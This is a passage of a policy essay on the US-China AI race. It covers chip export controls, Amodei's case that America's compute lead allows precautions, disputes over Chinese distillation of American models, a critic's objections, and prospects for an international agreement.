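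Anthropic made the same point when arguing for export controls. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* states that democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute" and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Mowshowitz reports that in November Amodei answered the objection about China by arguing that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, that would tighten controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. His position is similar to the "slight moderation" of January, but with a larger share of the lead available for precautions.

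Chinese models are nevertheless closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. American officials attribute this to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

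Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) describes a dispute about how much distillation matters. One unnamed American official said that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

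The case for slowing depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. A company that learns mostly from American models cannot get far ahead of them, so it would slow down if American companies did. On the official's view, China would therefore not "simply keep going" at its present speed, and better protection against distillation would add to the American lead. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese companies can make progress on their own, and the danger of the United States falling behind is greater. People who attribute China's success to copying and also expect it to pull ahead during an American slowdown need to explain where its new ideas would come from.

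Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities such a lead would cover and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also finds it contradictory to argue that AI might become powerful enough to outweigh all of those things while assuming that the American government would still control it. Amodei could reply that a Chinese lead and a loss of control over AI are both real dangers, and that he wants an American lead and a slower pace together to reduce both.

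China's public positions leave room for an agreement but do not commit it to one. Its leaders had set no national target for AGI in 2025 and had proposed international rules for AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to the hotline. None of these steps obliges Chinese companies to train models more slowly. Amodei offered little evidence that China would refuse an agreement. He wrote in January that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop, but in September he proposed that the United States try to reach an agreement with them.
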